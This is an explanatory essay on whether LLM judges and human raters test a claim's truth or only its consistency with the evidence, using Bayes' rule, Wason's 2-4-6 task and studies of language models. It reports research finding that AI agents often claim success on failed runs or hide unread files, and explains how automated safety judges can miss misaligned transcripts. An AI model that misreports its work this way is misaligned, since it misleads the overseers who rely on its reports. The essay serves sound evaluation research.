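# Do AI judges and human raters check whether a claim is true, or only whether the evidence is consistent with it?

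## What judges and raters decide, and how consistency differs from truth

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) prompted to grade, compare or verify outputs, usually those of another model. A human rater is a person paid to do the same work. AI developers rely on both because much of what language models produce, such as legal advice or two hours of work on a company's files, has no answer key that a short program could use to mark it like a multiple-choice test. Judges and raters may test whether a claim is true, or they may only check that the material agrees with it.

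*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes human raters choosing the better of two answers, giving marks on a scale or working through an expert's rubric. Their judgement has long served as the reference standard, but the work is slow and expensive, and raters disagree with one another. An LLM judge does much the same tasks faster. In the basic arrangement, it receives the output, the question, a rubric and perhaps a reference answer, and returns a score, a preference or a critique without looking at anything else. An agentic judge can also run code, query a database or open files before it decides. The survey traces the move to agentic judges to a limitation of the basic arrangement. When the output is the record of an AI agent, a model that uses software to carry out a task over many steps, the record may look complete while the files or the database are not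 in the state it describes.

Developers use AI judges' verdicts to rank models on benchmarks, to filter synthetic training text for new models, and as rewards in reinforcement learning, which shifts a model's behaviour towards whatever the judge scored highly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) similarly uses human verdicts to train a model towards the outputs that raters prefer. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) notes that LLM judges in production also moderate content, decide whether a draft goes back for another revision, and arbitrate between agents.

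Safety evaluations also depend on AI judges. Anthropic has used Petri, an open-source set of alignment tests, to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model stages scenarios for the new model, and a judge model then scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic says that in the original version, the judge's scores are also used to select the most concerning transcripts for human review, so a person may never see a transcript that the judge wrongly scores as harmless. Published safety reports also include results from automated testing. For example, Anthropic's system card for its model Mythos 5.1 reports a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour, based on an automated behavioural audit.

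### A tidy log and a row count

A claim is a statement that a judge must accept or reject, such as "the agent completed the task". Evidence is anything the judge observes that bears on the claim. Framing is text supplied with the case that suggests an answer or determines how the question is posed, without changing the facts to be judged. A cue is framing that an experimenter adds or varies while keeping the judged material fixed.

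Ground truth is the correct verdict, established independently of the judge. If a task leaves a checkable result, a program can establish the verdict by running tests or comparing the final state of a database with the state the task required. For other tasks, people have to establish it. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, needed about 200 hours of expert work to label the feedback that five models had written on students' faulty programs. Research on judges has not always aimed at ground truth in this sense. According to *AJ-Bench* (2026), early benchmarks for LLM judges mainly measured how well their outputs matched human judgements, and gave more weight to agreement about style than to factual or logical correctness.

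Suppose an agent has to move a table of 200 customer records from one database to another. A judge receives a message that the migration succeeded, along with the agent's log, and has to confirm or reject the message. The log shows that the connection opened, the table was created, the rows were copied, and the job finished without errors. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case, except that the judge can query the new database directly.

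In a consistency check, the judge asks only whether the evidence is what one would expect if the claim were true. The tidy log passes, since a successful migration would normally leave one. In a truth check, the judge asks whether the evidence is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, or establishes the fact directly. To compare the two cases using the log, the judge has to imagine a migration that went wrong and consider what its log would look like. If the agent's script hid an error message or copied the rows into the wrong table, the log might look just as tidy. To establish the fact directly, the judge can inspect the new database.

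Bayes' rule puts numbers on the difference. It gives the probability of a claim after some evidence has come in, starting from the probability before, which statisticians call the prior:

P(success | log) = P(success) × P(log | success) ÷ [P(success) × P(log | success) + P(failure) × P(log | failure)]

Suppose a tidy log appears after 95% of successful migrations and 80% of failed ones, and that success and failure were equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the probability of success given a tidy log is (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875, or about 54%, up from 50%. A judge that considered only the 95% figure would wrongly treat the log as strong evidence of success.

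A quicker way to see this is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. Evidence is diagnostic when the ratio is far from 1 in either direction. The row count does much better. Suppose that the new table holds exactly 200 rows after 98% of successes but only 4% of failures:

| What the judge finds | After a success | After a failure | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success, from an even prior |
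|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy log | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| Untidy log | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Right row count | 98% | 4% | 24.5 | 96% |
| Wrong row count | 2% | 96% | 0.02 | 2% |

The log's tidiness adds four points, while untidiness would have taken away thirty, so the same log can be poor evidence in one direction and fair evidence in the other. McKenzie notes in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation* that the two possible answers to one question usually differ in how much they discriminate. The row count doesn't guarantee a correct migration either, because a migration that cut every address off after twenty characters would still leave 200 rows. The 4% depends on how migrations tend to fail, and a judge without that information cannot assess how good its own check is.

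*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological research, reports that people often do the equivalent of considering only how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true, neglecting how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The first probability alone is not a legitimate basis for judging whether the hypothesis is credible, because evidence that fits several hypotheses equally well doesn't help people choose between them.

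The 80% is invented, but agents do produce signs of success after failures at similar rates. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that agents had recorded success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed AppWorld runs in which they recorded an explicit status. AppWorld is a set of tasks in email, payment and shopping apps. In simulated customer service, 45% of failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks ended with the agent asserting something that had not happened. The figure was 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs in which agents had to review a set of files but left some unread. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

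A browser agent's signal that it has completed a task can have almost no diagnostic value. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four of six text-based agents ended 99–100% of their runs in altered environments with the action that signals completion, but 54–85% of those runs had failed. Because these agents signaled completion in nearly every run, whether or not it had succeeded, the signal's likelihood ratio was close to 1. One agent submitted a product return, received a forged success response and declared the job finished without looking at the order's status. The response was consistent with a completed return, but the agent would have had to read the order again to check whether the return had gone through.

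### The suspicion and its rivals

The suspicion about judges and raters consists of four premises, and the last is also what the other three would lead one to expect:

1. The claim that comes with the case decides what the judge looks for.
2. What the judge looks for would often appear even if the claim were false.
3. The judge does not discount the evidence for that.
4. So the verdict moves with the claim while the facts stay fixed.

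In the migration case, a judge told that the run succeeded would look for signs of success (a habit psychologists call positive testing), find the tidy log and pass the run. A judge told that the run failed would look for signs of trouble, which long logs usually contain, such as a retry or a warning about an outdated setting. Suppose such a line appears after 70% of failures and 60% of successes. Finding it should lower the probability of success from 50% to 46%, while finding the tidy log should raise it from 50% to 54%. These probabilities are close, yet the first judge would pass the run and the second would fail it.

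McKenzie argues that testing a claim in only one direction wastes effort but need not mislead, so long as the tester allows for it when weighing the result. For example, a judge that reads only the log and ends up 54% confident has made no mistake. The argument that judges err therefore depends on their failing to make this allowance, and there is some evidence that LLM judges fail to make it. Advani found that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 rated runs that ended in confident language as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 points on a scale of 0 to 1, regardless of the actual outcome.

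In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the basic experiment for testing the last premise. They change the prompt without affecting whether the answers are correct, for example by attaching an invented book citation to the worse of two answers, and compare the judge's verdicts before and after. A difference shows that the change affected the verdict, but it does not show why, and at least four explanations compete with the suspicion.

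A judge that cannot open the database, or lacks knowledge of what the table should contain, has little besides the claim to go on, so following the claim is not a failure of reasoning. An experimenter can supply the missing fact and check whether the judge still follows the claim. But missing knowledge cannot explain some errors. In two worked cases from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares LLM judges with expert markers on students' mathematics, the judge identifies the student's key error and still gives too high a mark.

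Acquiescence, a tendency to answer yes whatever the question asserts, would change verdicts without any search for evidence. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks for it by putting each question in a positive and a negative form, such as whether a text is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. A judge's contradiction rate, which the paper calls inconsistency, is how often it gives incompatible answers to the two forms, and the share of yes answers across both shows whether it leans toward yes or no. A consistency check can produce the same pattern, because a judge that looks for success when asked about success, and for failure when asked about failure, may find evidence of both. A log that contains nothing fitting the claim would help distinguish the two explanations, since an acquiescent judge should still answer yes, while a judge checking for consistency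 should answer no.

A judge may also check the evidence properly and then defer to whoever supplied the claim. Brown and colleagues describe a judge that confirmed all 200 rows but still failed the run because a note attributed to an expert had called it a failure. Some deference is sensible, since a reviewer's opinion is evidence. If the reviewer is right nine times in ten, whether or not the migration succeeded, the note has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 9 against success. But the judge also has a row count with a ratio of 24.5 in favour, and together they put the probability of success at about 73%, so the judge should still pass the run. An experimenter can isolate deference by keeping the asserted verdict the same and changing only its source.

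Judges and raters may accept a false answer simply because they are following instructions, which is the most innocent of the rival explanations. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes a standard set-up for grading short factual answers in which the judge must decide whether an answer is correct with respect to the reference it has received, and an ideal judge does exactly that. People work under similar rules. *Judging the Judges* (2024) told its human annotators to count an answer as correct if it meant the same as one of the reference answers. A rater who follows such a rule and passes an answer that matches a mistaken reference has done the job as set. The way to test this explanation is to keep the material the same and change the instruction.

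### Scoring the judge

A judge's true-positive rate is the share of correct items it accepts, and its true-negative rate is the share of incorrect items it rejects. On the invented figures, a judge that passes every migration with a tidy log would have a true-positive rate of 95% and a true-negative rate of 20%.

Jain and colleagues had 14 models assess feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school students. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. These errors had little effect on overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with exactly those two rates would be correct about 91% of the time, while one that accepted everything would be correct about 92.5% of the time. Checking only for consistency would produce this pattern, but so could a tendency to agree or a lack of programming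 knowledge.

A judge's verdict is evidence of whether an item is correct. The strength of a pass is its likelihood ratio, which is the share of correct items the judge accepts divided by the share of incorrect items it accepts. If a judge accepts 96% of correct items and rejects 25% of incorrect ones, the ratio is 0.96 ÷ 0.75, or 1.28. A pass would then raise a 50% prior probability that an item is correct to only 56%.

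These errors also distort benchmark scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect judge tends to overstate the accuracy of weak models and understate that of strong ones. The judge that passes every tidy log would give a score of 87.5% to an agent that succeeds 50% of the time and 89% to one that succeeds 60% of the time, so a ten-point improvement in success rate would raise the score by only 1.5 points.

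To find a cue's effect, which neither rate measures, Brown and colleagues have each item judged with and without the cue, take the majority of three verdicts each time to reduce the effect of chance, and compare the results with ground truth. A harmful flip is a correct verdict that the cue turns wrong, and a helpful flip is a wrong verdict that it turns correct. The harmful flip rate counts only items the judge got right without the cue, and the helpful flip rate only those it got wrong, so subtracting one from the other does not give the cue's net effect. For example, if a judge is right on 90 of 100 items without the cue, a harmful flip rate of 10% and a helpful flip rate of 30% mean that the cue makes nine correct verdicts wrong and three wrong verdicts correct. A helpful flip does not prove that the judge checked anything, because a judge that copies every note it receives will produce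 one whenever the note is right and its own first verdict was wrong.

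## Testing a claim by looking where it predicts a yes

The first premise of the suspicion is that what people look for when they test a claim depends on the claim. Psychologists have studied this since 1960. There is good evidence that people search this way even when they have no stake in the claim, which Nickerson finds surprising. Whether they are wrong to do so is harder to say, and depends partly on how common the thing they are looking for is.

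### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that the numbers followed a simple rule. Each student tried to discover the rule by writing down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and the experimenter said whether each set followed the rule. Students kept a written record of the answers and were to announce a rule only when highly confident of it. If the rule they announced was wrong, the experimenter told them so, and they continued until they found the right one, gave up or ran past 45 minutes.

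The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude", but Wason deliberately chose an example that suggested something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. One student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, was told yes each time, and announced that the rule was to add two. Every set that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so more tests of this kind could never have produced a no. A yes to 8-10-12 is certain under either rule, so its likelihood ratio is 1. To discover her mistake, she had to propose a set that her own rule excluded, such as 2-4-7, and get an unexpected yes. Trying 6-4-2 would not have revealed the mistake, because it breaks both rules and she would have got the no she expected.

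Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. For each student, Wason divided the number of proposed sets that did not fit the reasons the student had given by the number that did. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six who were right and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. Fifteen of the 22 had proposed only sets that fitted their reasons. The successful students also tried more sets before their first announcement, eight on average, while the others tried fewer than four. One successful student began with even numbers going up in twos, moved to even numbers going up in fours, reversed the order, tried 8-54-98 and then 1-17-23, and found the rule in nine minutes.

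Hearing that they were wrong helped many of the rest. Thirteen students announced exactly one wrong rule, and ten of them got it right at the next attempt. But in more than half of cases, the first set a student tried after a rejection still fitted the rejected rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. This reminded Wason of magical thinking, in which people blame a spell's failure on a mistake in how they said it.

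Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a problem does not look scientific. He conceded that familiarity with number-series puzzles might have led students to expect a single right continuation. Another objection, which Nickerson traces to a 1962 commentary by Wetherick, is that you can't tell from a set of numbers why someone chose it. A student who proposes 3-5-7 may be trying to confirm "up by two" or to eliminate "even numbers". Wason did collect students' reasons, but a student with several ideas in mind may write down only one.

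### Interviewing a supposed extravert

In Wason's task the students came up with their own hypotheses, but a judge usually gets the claim from someone else. Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, set up a situation closer to the judge's. They gave each of 58 women at the University of Minnesota a description of an extravert or an introvert and told her to prepare to interview a stranger. She chose 12 questions from a list of 26 to find out whether the stranger fitted the description. Other students had already judged 11 of the questions to be typical of those people ask known extraverts, such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" They judged another ten to suit known introverts, such as what the person dislikes about loud parties, and five to be neutral.

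Women given the extravert description chose more of the extravert questions, and women given the introvert description chose more of the introvert ones. The result was the same whether the experimenter presented the description as the stranger's own test results or as a familiar type of person who might or might not resemble the stranger. In a later round, Snyder and Swann told participants that the stranger belonged to a sorority in which either 7 or 23 of the 30 members were extraverts. Participants who heard 23 rated the stranger as more likely to be an extravert, but both groups chose much the same questions. A $25 prize for the most informative set of questions didn't change the pattern either.

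Snyder and Swann also let 40 interviews go ahead. Twelve listeners, who knew nothing about the hypotheses, heard recordings of the answers without the questions. They rated people whose interviewers had been testing for extraversion as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic than those whose interviewers had been testing for introversion. The study was small, and the overall difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). The questions had shaped the answers, so even listeners with no hypothesis to confirm came away with a slanted impression. An automated audit in which one model stages the scenarios and another scores the transcripts could go wrong in the same way, even if the scoring model were unbiased.

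Observers may also treat a leading question itself as evidence about the person who has to answer it. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, proposed that observers do this because they assume the questioner had grounds for asking.

The list of questions partly caused the original result. It had only five neutral questions, so every participant had to choose at least seven leading ones. A question about livening up a party is also a poor test of extraversion, because introverts accept its premise too and give much the same answer. In later experiments with better questions, people chose reasonably informative ones, though they still preferred questions to which the hypothesis predicted a yes. To find out whether someone is an introvert, for example, they would ask "Are you shy?", which is a perfectly good question.

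### When the expected yes is the better place to look

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, based a general reply to Wason on the distinction between positive and negative tests. A positive test examines a case that the hypothesis predicts will have the property in question, and a negative test examines one that it predicts will lack it. Klayman and Ha accepted that people mostly run positive tests, and argued that this is a sensible default that fails under particular conditions. Wason had built one of those conditions into his task.

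Their argument starts from two sets, the cases that the hypothesis picks out and the cases that really have the property. The two can stand in five relations. For a student who believes that the rule is "up by two", they look like this:

| How the hypothesis relates to the truth | Example of a true rule | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lies inside the truth (too narrow) | Any increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2-4-7 fits |
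| The two partly overlap | Three even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 fails | Yes: 4-6-2 fits |
| It surrounds the truth (too broad) | Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 fails | No |
| The two have nothing in common | Decreasing numbers | Yes, every time | Yes: 6-4-2 fits |
| The two are identical | Up by two | No | No |

Wason's task belongs in the first row, the only row in which no positive test can expose a wrong hypothesis. In the third row, by contrast, a student who tried only sets that did not go up by two would never discover the error. The fourth relation could not have arisen in Wason's experiment, because the students already knew that 2-4-6 fitted the rule.

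The advice to "seek disconfirmation" can therefore mean testing cases that the hypothesis says will lack the property, or testing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. Psychologists mostly measured the first, while philosophers of science such as Karl Popper recommended the second. The two coincide in Wason's task but can conflict elsewhere.

A tester usually doesn't know which row applies, but can often estimate which kind of test is likelier to expose a mistake. Let h be the share of all cases that the hypothesis picks out, and t the share that really have the property. Let z+ be the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis, which is the share of picked-out cases that lack the property. Let z− be the chance that a negative test refutes it, which is the share of the remaining cases that have the property after all. The cases with the property are those that the hypothesis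 picked out correctly plus those that it missed:

t = h(1 − z+) + (1 − h)z−

Solving for z+ gives Klayman and Ha's result:

z+ = 1 − t/h + z−(1 − h)/h

If the hypothesis is about the right size, so that h equals t, the first two terms cancel and z+ equals z− multiplied by (1 − h)/h. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a hypothesis about risk factors also picks out 100 people. If 5% of the 900 people outside the risk group are ill, that accounts for 45 of the patients with the disease. The other 55 are in the risk group, so the remaining 45 people in that group are healthy. A positive test, which checks someone in the risk group, therefore has a 45% chance of exposing a flaw in the hypothesis. A negative test, which checks someone outside the group, has a 5% chance, and Klayman and Ha compare it to searching for a needle in a haystack.

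When the property is common, a negative test is more likely to refute the hypothesis. At h = t = 0.9 the multiplier is one-ninth, so if a negative test has a 45% chance of refuting the hypothesis, a positive test has a 5% chance. In general, a positive test is more likely to refute the hypothesis when the hypothesis picks out less than half of all cases and at least as many cases as have the property. A negative test is more likely to refute it when it picks out more than half of all cases and no more cases than have the property. Otherwise, which test is better depends on the error rates.

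Klayman and Ha thought that most real hypotheses concern a minority of cases, such as people with a particular illness, and pick out roughly the right number of them. If so, people's habit of testing where they expect a yes usually serves them well. Wason's rule also covered a minority, since about one random triple in six is in increasing order, but the habit failed there because "up by two" picks out far fewer triples. Feedback in real life is also less reliable than Wason's, so one refutation may be a fluke. This barely changes the advice, since the better kind of test is then the one whose chance of refutation is furthest above the error rate that even the best possible hypothesis would have.

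Klayman and Ha did not write about graders, so applying the formula to graders is an extrapolation. Passing an answer in effect puts it in the "correct" set, so rechecking a pass is a positive test of the grader's standards. Most answers that a judge sees may be correct, as was 92.5% of the feedback in Jain and colleagues' study. At that rate, a judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid would pass about 944 of every 1,000 items, 56 of them wrongly, and reject the other 56, 37 of them wrongly. An auditor would find errors in about 6% of the passes and about 66% of the rejections.

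The kind of error that is easier to find may matter less, though. Klayman and Ha contrast an employer, who may care mostly about avoiding incompetent hires, with a doctor facing a dangerous infectious disease, who cares mostly about missed cases. The employer should recheck the people who passed, and the doctor should recheck those who tested negative. An auditor worried about bad answers getting through has to recheck passes, even though 94% of those checks will find no error. Like the employer, human reviewers who read only the transcripts a judge scored as most concerning are rechecking only the cases that were selected, so they can catch only the judge's false alarms.

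### Giving the alternative a name

Klayman and Ha expected people to look for what distinguishes the cases without a property when most cases have it. If 80% of a population had a disease, for example, investigators would start looking for what makes the others immune. A judge that sees mostly correct answers could similarly set out to find the wrong ones. This doesn't change the chance that rechecking a rejected answer exposes an error. But the recheck is now a positive test, so a tester who habitually looks where the hypothesis predicts a yes will recheck rejected answers.

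Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment by Tweney and colleagues that worked on this principle. It was Wason's task with different labels. The experimenter called each triple DAX or MED instead of saying whether it fit the rule. DAX meant any increasing triple and MED meant everything else, so the labels carried the same information as yes and no, but participants solved the task much more often.

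These participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two rules, each with its own hypothesis, and ran positive tests on both. Someone who thinks that DAX means "up by two" will probably think that MED means "not up by two", and will at some point propose 2-4-7, expecting it to be MED. They are told it is DAX, which disproves their first hypothesis. Most of Wason's students failed to disprove theirs, but this participant did so by testing a case where they expected a yes.

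### Language models as players

Two papers from 2026 had language models play versions of Wason's game. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the number triples but varied the rule. Each game started from a triple that fitted four rules, including the hidden one. For example, 97-67-37 fits the rules "all primes", "at least one prime", "never increasing" and "all positive". In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess at the rule and then proposed a triple to test. It was told whether the triple fitted the hidden rule, but never whether its guess was right. The game counted as solved if any of the model's guesses was correct.

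Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight models on 80 games each. They ran three of the models both with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They divided the number of test triples that contradicted the model's current guess by the number that fitted it, a measure close to Wason's.

| Model | Solved, no thinking | Ratio | Solved, with thinking | Ratio |
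|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | 0.37 | | |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | | | 35% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | | | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | | 73% | 0.66 |

Every ratio is below 1, so all the models mostly proposed triples they expected to fit. At the lowest ratio, about one test in eight contradicted the guess. No model came near the ratio of 1.79 for Wason's six successful students, and several were below the 0.24 for the students whose first announcement was wrong. Testing didn't help GPT-4o solve any game, because its first guess was already correct in every game it solved.

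Across models, a higher ratio went with more solved games, as it had among Wason's students. But with thinking switched on, each of the three Qwen3 models solved more games while running a smaller share of disconfirming tests. Jhaveri and colleagues accept that less confirmation bias cannot explain those gains. Thinking may have helped the models form better guesses or learn more from the answers they received. Among the six models that used thinking, four had higher ratios in the games they solved than in those they failed, but the two smallest had lower ones.

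The ratio is also an imperfect measure of bad testing because, as Klayman and Ha explained, a triple that fits the current guess can still refute it if the guess is too broad. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that most of their hidden rules are broad, so most wrong guesses should be too narrow.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) addressed the problem more directly by recording how each guess related to the truth. It used words instead of numbers, partly because the 2-4-6 task probably appears in models' training data. A model might see a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, which suggest "vertebrates", when the hidden category is "animals". It then had 20 turns to test three new items or guess the category, and it was told whether each guess was right. At every test it had to state its hypothesis and explain its choice of items, and a separate call to the same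 model used that explanation to classify the test as positive or negative. This partly answers Wetherick's objection about hidden intentions.

Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of its games and ran positive tests 27% of the time. The models without built-in reasoning ran positive tests 66–82% of the time, and the best of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. But GPT-5-Nano, a small reasoning model, won only 12%. In a statistical model of all 1,200 games that allowed for differences between the language models, the odds of winning with only positive tests were about 1/63 of the odds with none. The same association appeared within single models. For example, GPT-5.2-Chat ran positive tests 20% of the time in the games it won and 50% in those it lost.

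Bertolazzi and colleagues designed their games so that positive tests would usually fail to refute a wrong hypothesis. For every model except GPT-5.2-Chat, the hypothesis lay inside the truth, as in Wason's trap, in more than half of all test turns. The correlation between positive testing and winning therefore shows that models differ in how well they cope with this trap, but not that positive testing is a bad policy in general, although the paper calls the share of positive tests "confirmation bias". Refuting hypotheses also does not guarantee finding a good one. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its current hypothesis in 59% of its tests and GPT-5.2-Chat in 50%, yet GPT-5.2-Chat was the best player. In the games that stronger models lost, they had often proposed hypotheses about the spelling of the words, such as that all the items began with the same letter. GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one such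 hypothesis in 92% of its losses.

Models loosely resemble people in how they test claims. Both tend to look where they expect a yes, which hurts them when their hypothesis is too narrow. The size of this tendency varies so much, from 24% positive tests to 82% in the word game, that it is hard to regard as a fixed trait of language models. It also responds to instructions, since a prompt based on the DAX and MED labels raised success in eight of Jhaveri and colleagues' eleven set-ups. The models' success rates are not comparable with those of Wason's students, who had only one rule to find and could learn that an announcement was wrong. By Jhaveri and colleagues' count, 21 of those 29 students eventually found the rule.

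### From finding a rule to judging an answer

None of these players was judging a finished answer. Jhaveri and colleagues note that their experiment concerns how a model selects evidence, while most other work on confirmation bias in language models concerns how a model evaluates a claim it has been given. The difference is small for an agentic judge, because it has to decide which files to open and which queries to run. A judge without tools cannot gather evidence, but it can still read selectively.

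Klayman and Ha also treat attention as a kind of search. In one type of experiment, people see a series of days on which someone did or did not seed the clouds and it did or did not rain, and then decide whether seeding brings rain. In a 1985 version, people could save some of the days for later reference, and the most common choice was to save only the days with seeding. A judge with a long log and a claim of success might read the log in a similar way, although an experiment on people judging cloud seeding can only suggest this.

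A larger difference is that Wason's students went wrong because their hypotheses were too narrow, whereas a false claim that an answer is correct or a task is complete tends to be too broad. Suppose a judge is checking the claim that all 200 customer addresses arrived intact after a migration. If the claim is false, the intact records are only some of the 200 it covers. This is the third row of the table of relations, where only a positive test can refute the hypothesis. Telling this judge to look outside its hypothesis, as one would have told Wason's students, would be useless, because the claim covers every record and leaves no negative test to run.

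The judge can seek disconfirmation in the other sense, by choosing the rows most likely to be damaged. Suppose the migration cut every address off after twenty characters. A judge that opens three rows with short addresses will find them intact, while one that sorts the table by length and opens the longest addresses will find the fault immediately, though both are running positive tests. Similarly, a judge checking the claim that a function handles every input can try an ordinary list of numbers or an empty list, which is more likely to make the function fail.

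Some answers, especially explanations, resemble Wason's task. If an agent reports that a website fails only when its cache is full, a judge can fill the cache repeatedly and see the site fail each time. But the site may also fail when the cache is empty, and the judge will discover this only by testing a case where the explanation predicts no failure. So a judge needs to work out how the claim could be wrong before it can tell which cases are worth checking.

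People are better at this when the setting makes the possible mistake obvious. In another of Wason's puzzles, they see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and have to say which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose the E and the 4, or the E alone. The 4 is useless because the rule allows a consonant behind an even number. They also need to turn over the 7, because a vowel behind it would break the rule. Klayman and Ha report that people do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, because they can see that they need to check the beer drinkers and the people under 19.

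The claim that an agent's report of success can be trusted has the same form: if the agent reports success, the task succeeded. The runs to check are those where the agent reported success and those that failed, whatever the agent said about them. Advani started with the failed runs and found that agents often recorded success in them. Starting with runs already known to have succeeded would have been like turning over the 4, because those runs could not break the rule whatever the agents said.

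## Evidence that would turn up whether or not the claim is true

Pseudodiagnosticity is the habit of judging a claim by how well the evidence fits it, without asking how well the same evidence fits the alternative. A judge does this if it passes the database migration only because the log is tidy. Psychologists at Bowling Green State University named the habit in 1979 and thought it clearly irrational. Later work has made it look more reasonable and has shown more precisely when it leads to a wrong verdict.

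### The pot and the two islands

*Pseudodiagnosticity misdiagnosed?* (Bond, Ormerod and Ball, 2013) describes the task in the 1979 experiment. Participants imagined that they were undersea explorers who had found a pot from one of two islands. The pot had curved handles and was made of smooth clay. Participants could uncover two of four hidden figures: the share of each island's pots with curved handles, and the share made of smooth clay. To learn anything from the handles about which island the pot came from, they needed the handle figures for both islands. The overwhelming majority chose two figures that were not for the same feature, and most often both were for the same island.

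The same group repeated the task with 167 psychology students, who worked through four pots. Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981), in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, give the hidden figures for the first pot, which had a wide mouth and curved handles:

| | Coral Island | Shell Island |
|---|---|---|
| Wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
| Curved handles | 52% | 58% |

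Both of the pot's features are more common on Shell Island, so the pot more likely came from there, with a probability of about 55% if the features are independent. A student who uncovered both Coral figures would see that each feature appeared on most Coral pots, and would probably say Coral. Only 38 of the 167 students chose a matching pair for this pot, fewer than the third expected if they had picked at random.

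After naming an island, students learned whether they were right, and this feedback often misled them. In the control group, 41 students chose a mismatched pair for the third pot and happened to name the correct island. All 41 chose a mismatched pair again for the fourth. The other group also had to uncover a third figure each time, which always completed a pair. Among students who had chosen a mismatched pair for the first pot and named the wrong island, 22 of 39 in this group then switched to matching pairs, compared with 9 of 44 in the control group.

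By the fourth pot, 67% of the control group were still choosing mismatched pairs. Every one of them named an island, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the booklet did not offer "can't tell" as an answer until later.

Training in diagnosis doesn't seem to help much. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes a test of 65 advanced medical students. A patient with a fever and a rash had one of two equally common diseases. The students knew that 84% of people with disease A get the rash, and they could uncover one more figure. To get the likelihood ratio, they needed the rate of the rash in disease B. Only 11 students chose the figure that completed the ratio in both of the problems they received.

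### Was it a mistake?

Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, argue that the usual choice is often the best one. Someone who knows nothing about a hidden percentage can treat every value as equally likely, so the average is 50%. Suppose 75% of Coral pots have wide mouths and the other percentages are hidden. Using 50% for Shell, the probability that a wide-mouthed pot came from Coral is 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.50), or 60%.

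Another figure is useful only if it could change the answer. If only 10% of Coral pots turn out to have curved handles, the probability of Shell rises from 40% to 77%. If 90% of Shell pots turn out to have wide mouths, it rises only to 55%. Crupi and colleagues averaged over all the possible values and found that, when two hypotheses are equally likely, it is better to get a second figure about the same hypothesis if the known figure is above 50%, and a figure about the other hypothesis if it is below 50%.

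People's choices roughly follow this rule. In a 1993 experiment by Mynatt and colleagues, 59% of participants asked for a second figure about the same hypothesis when the known figure was 65%. When the known figure was 35%, 57% asked about the other hypothesis. In the 65% case, the supposedly worthless second figure about the same hypothesis would raise the expected chance of a right answer from about 57% to 65%, while the supposedly correct choice, a figure about the other hypothesis, would raise it to only 62%. Crupi and colleagues argue that these experiments could not distinguish good reasoners from biased ones, not that people generally weigh evidence well.

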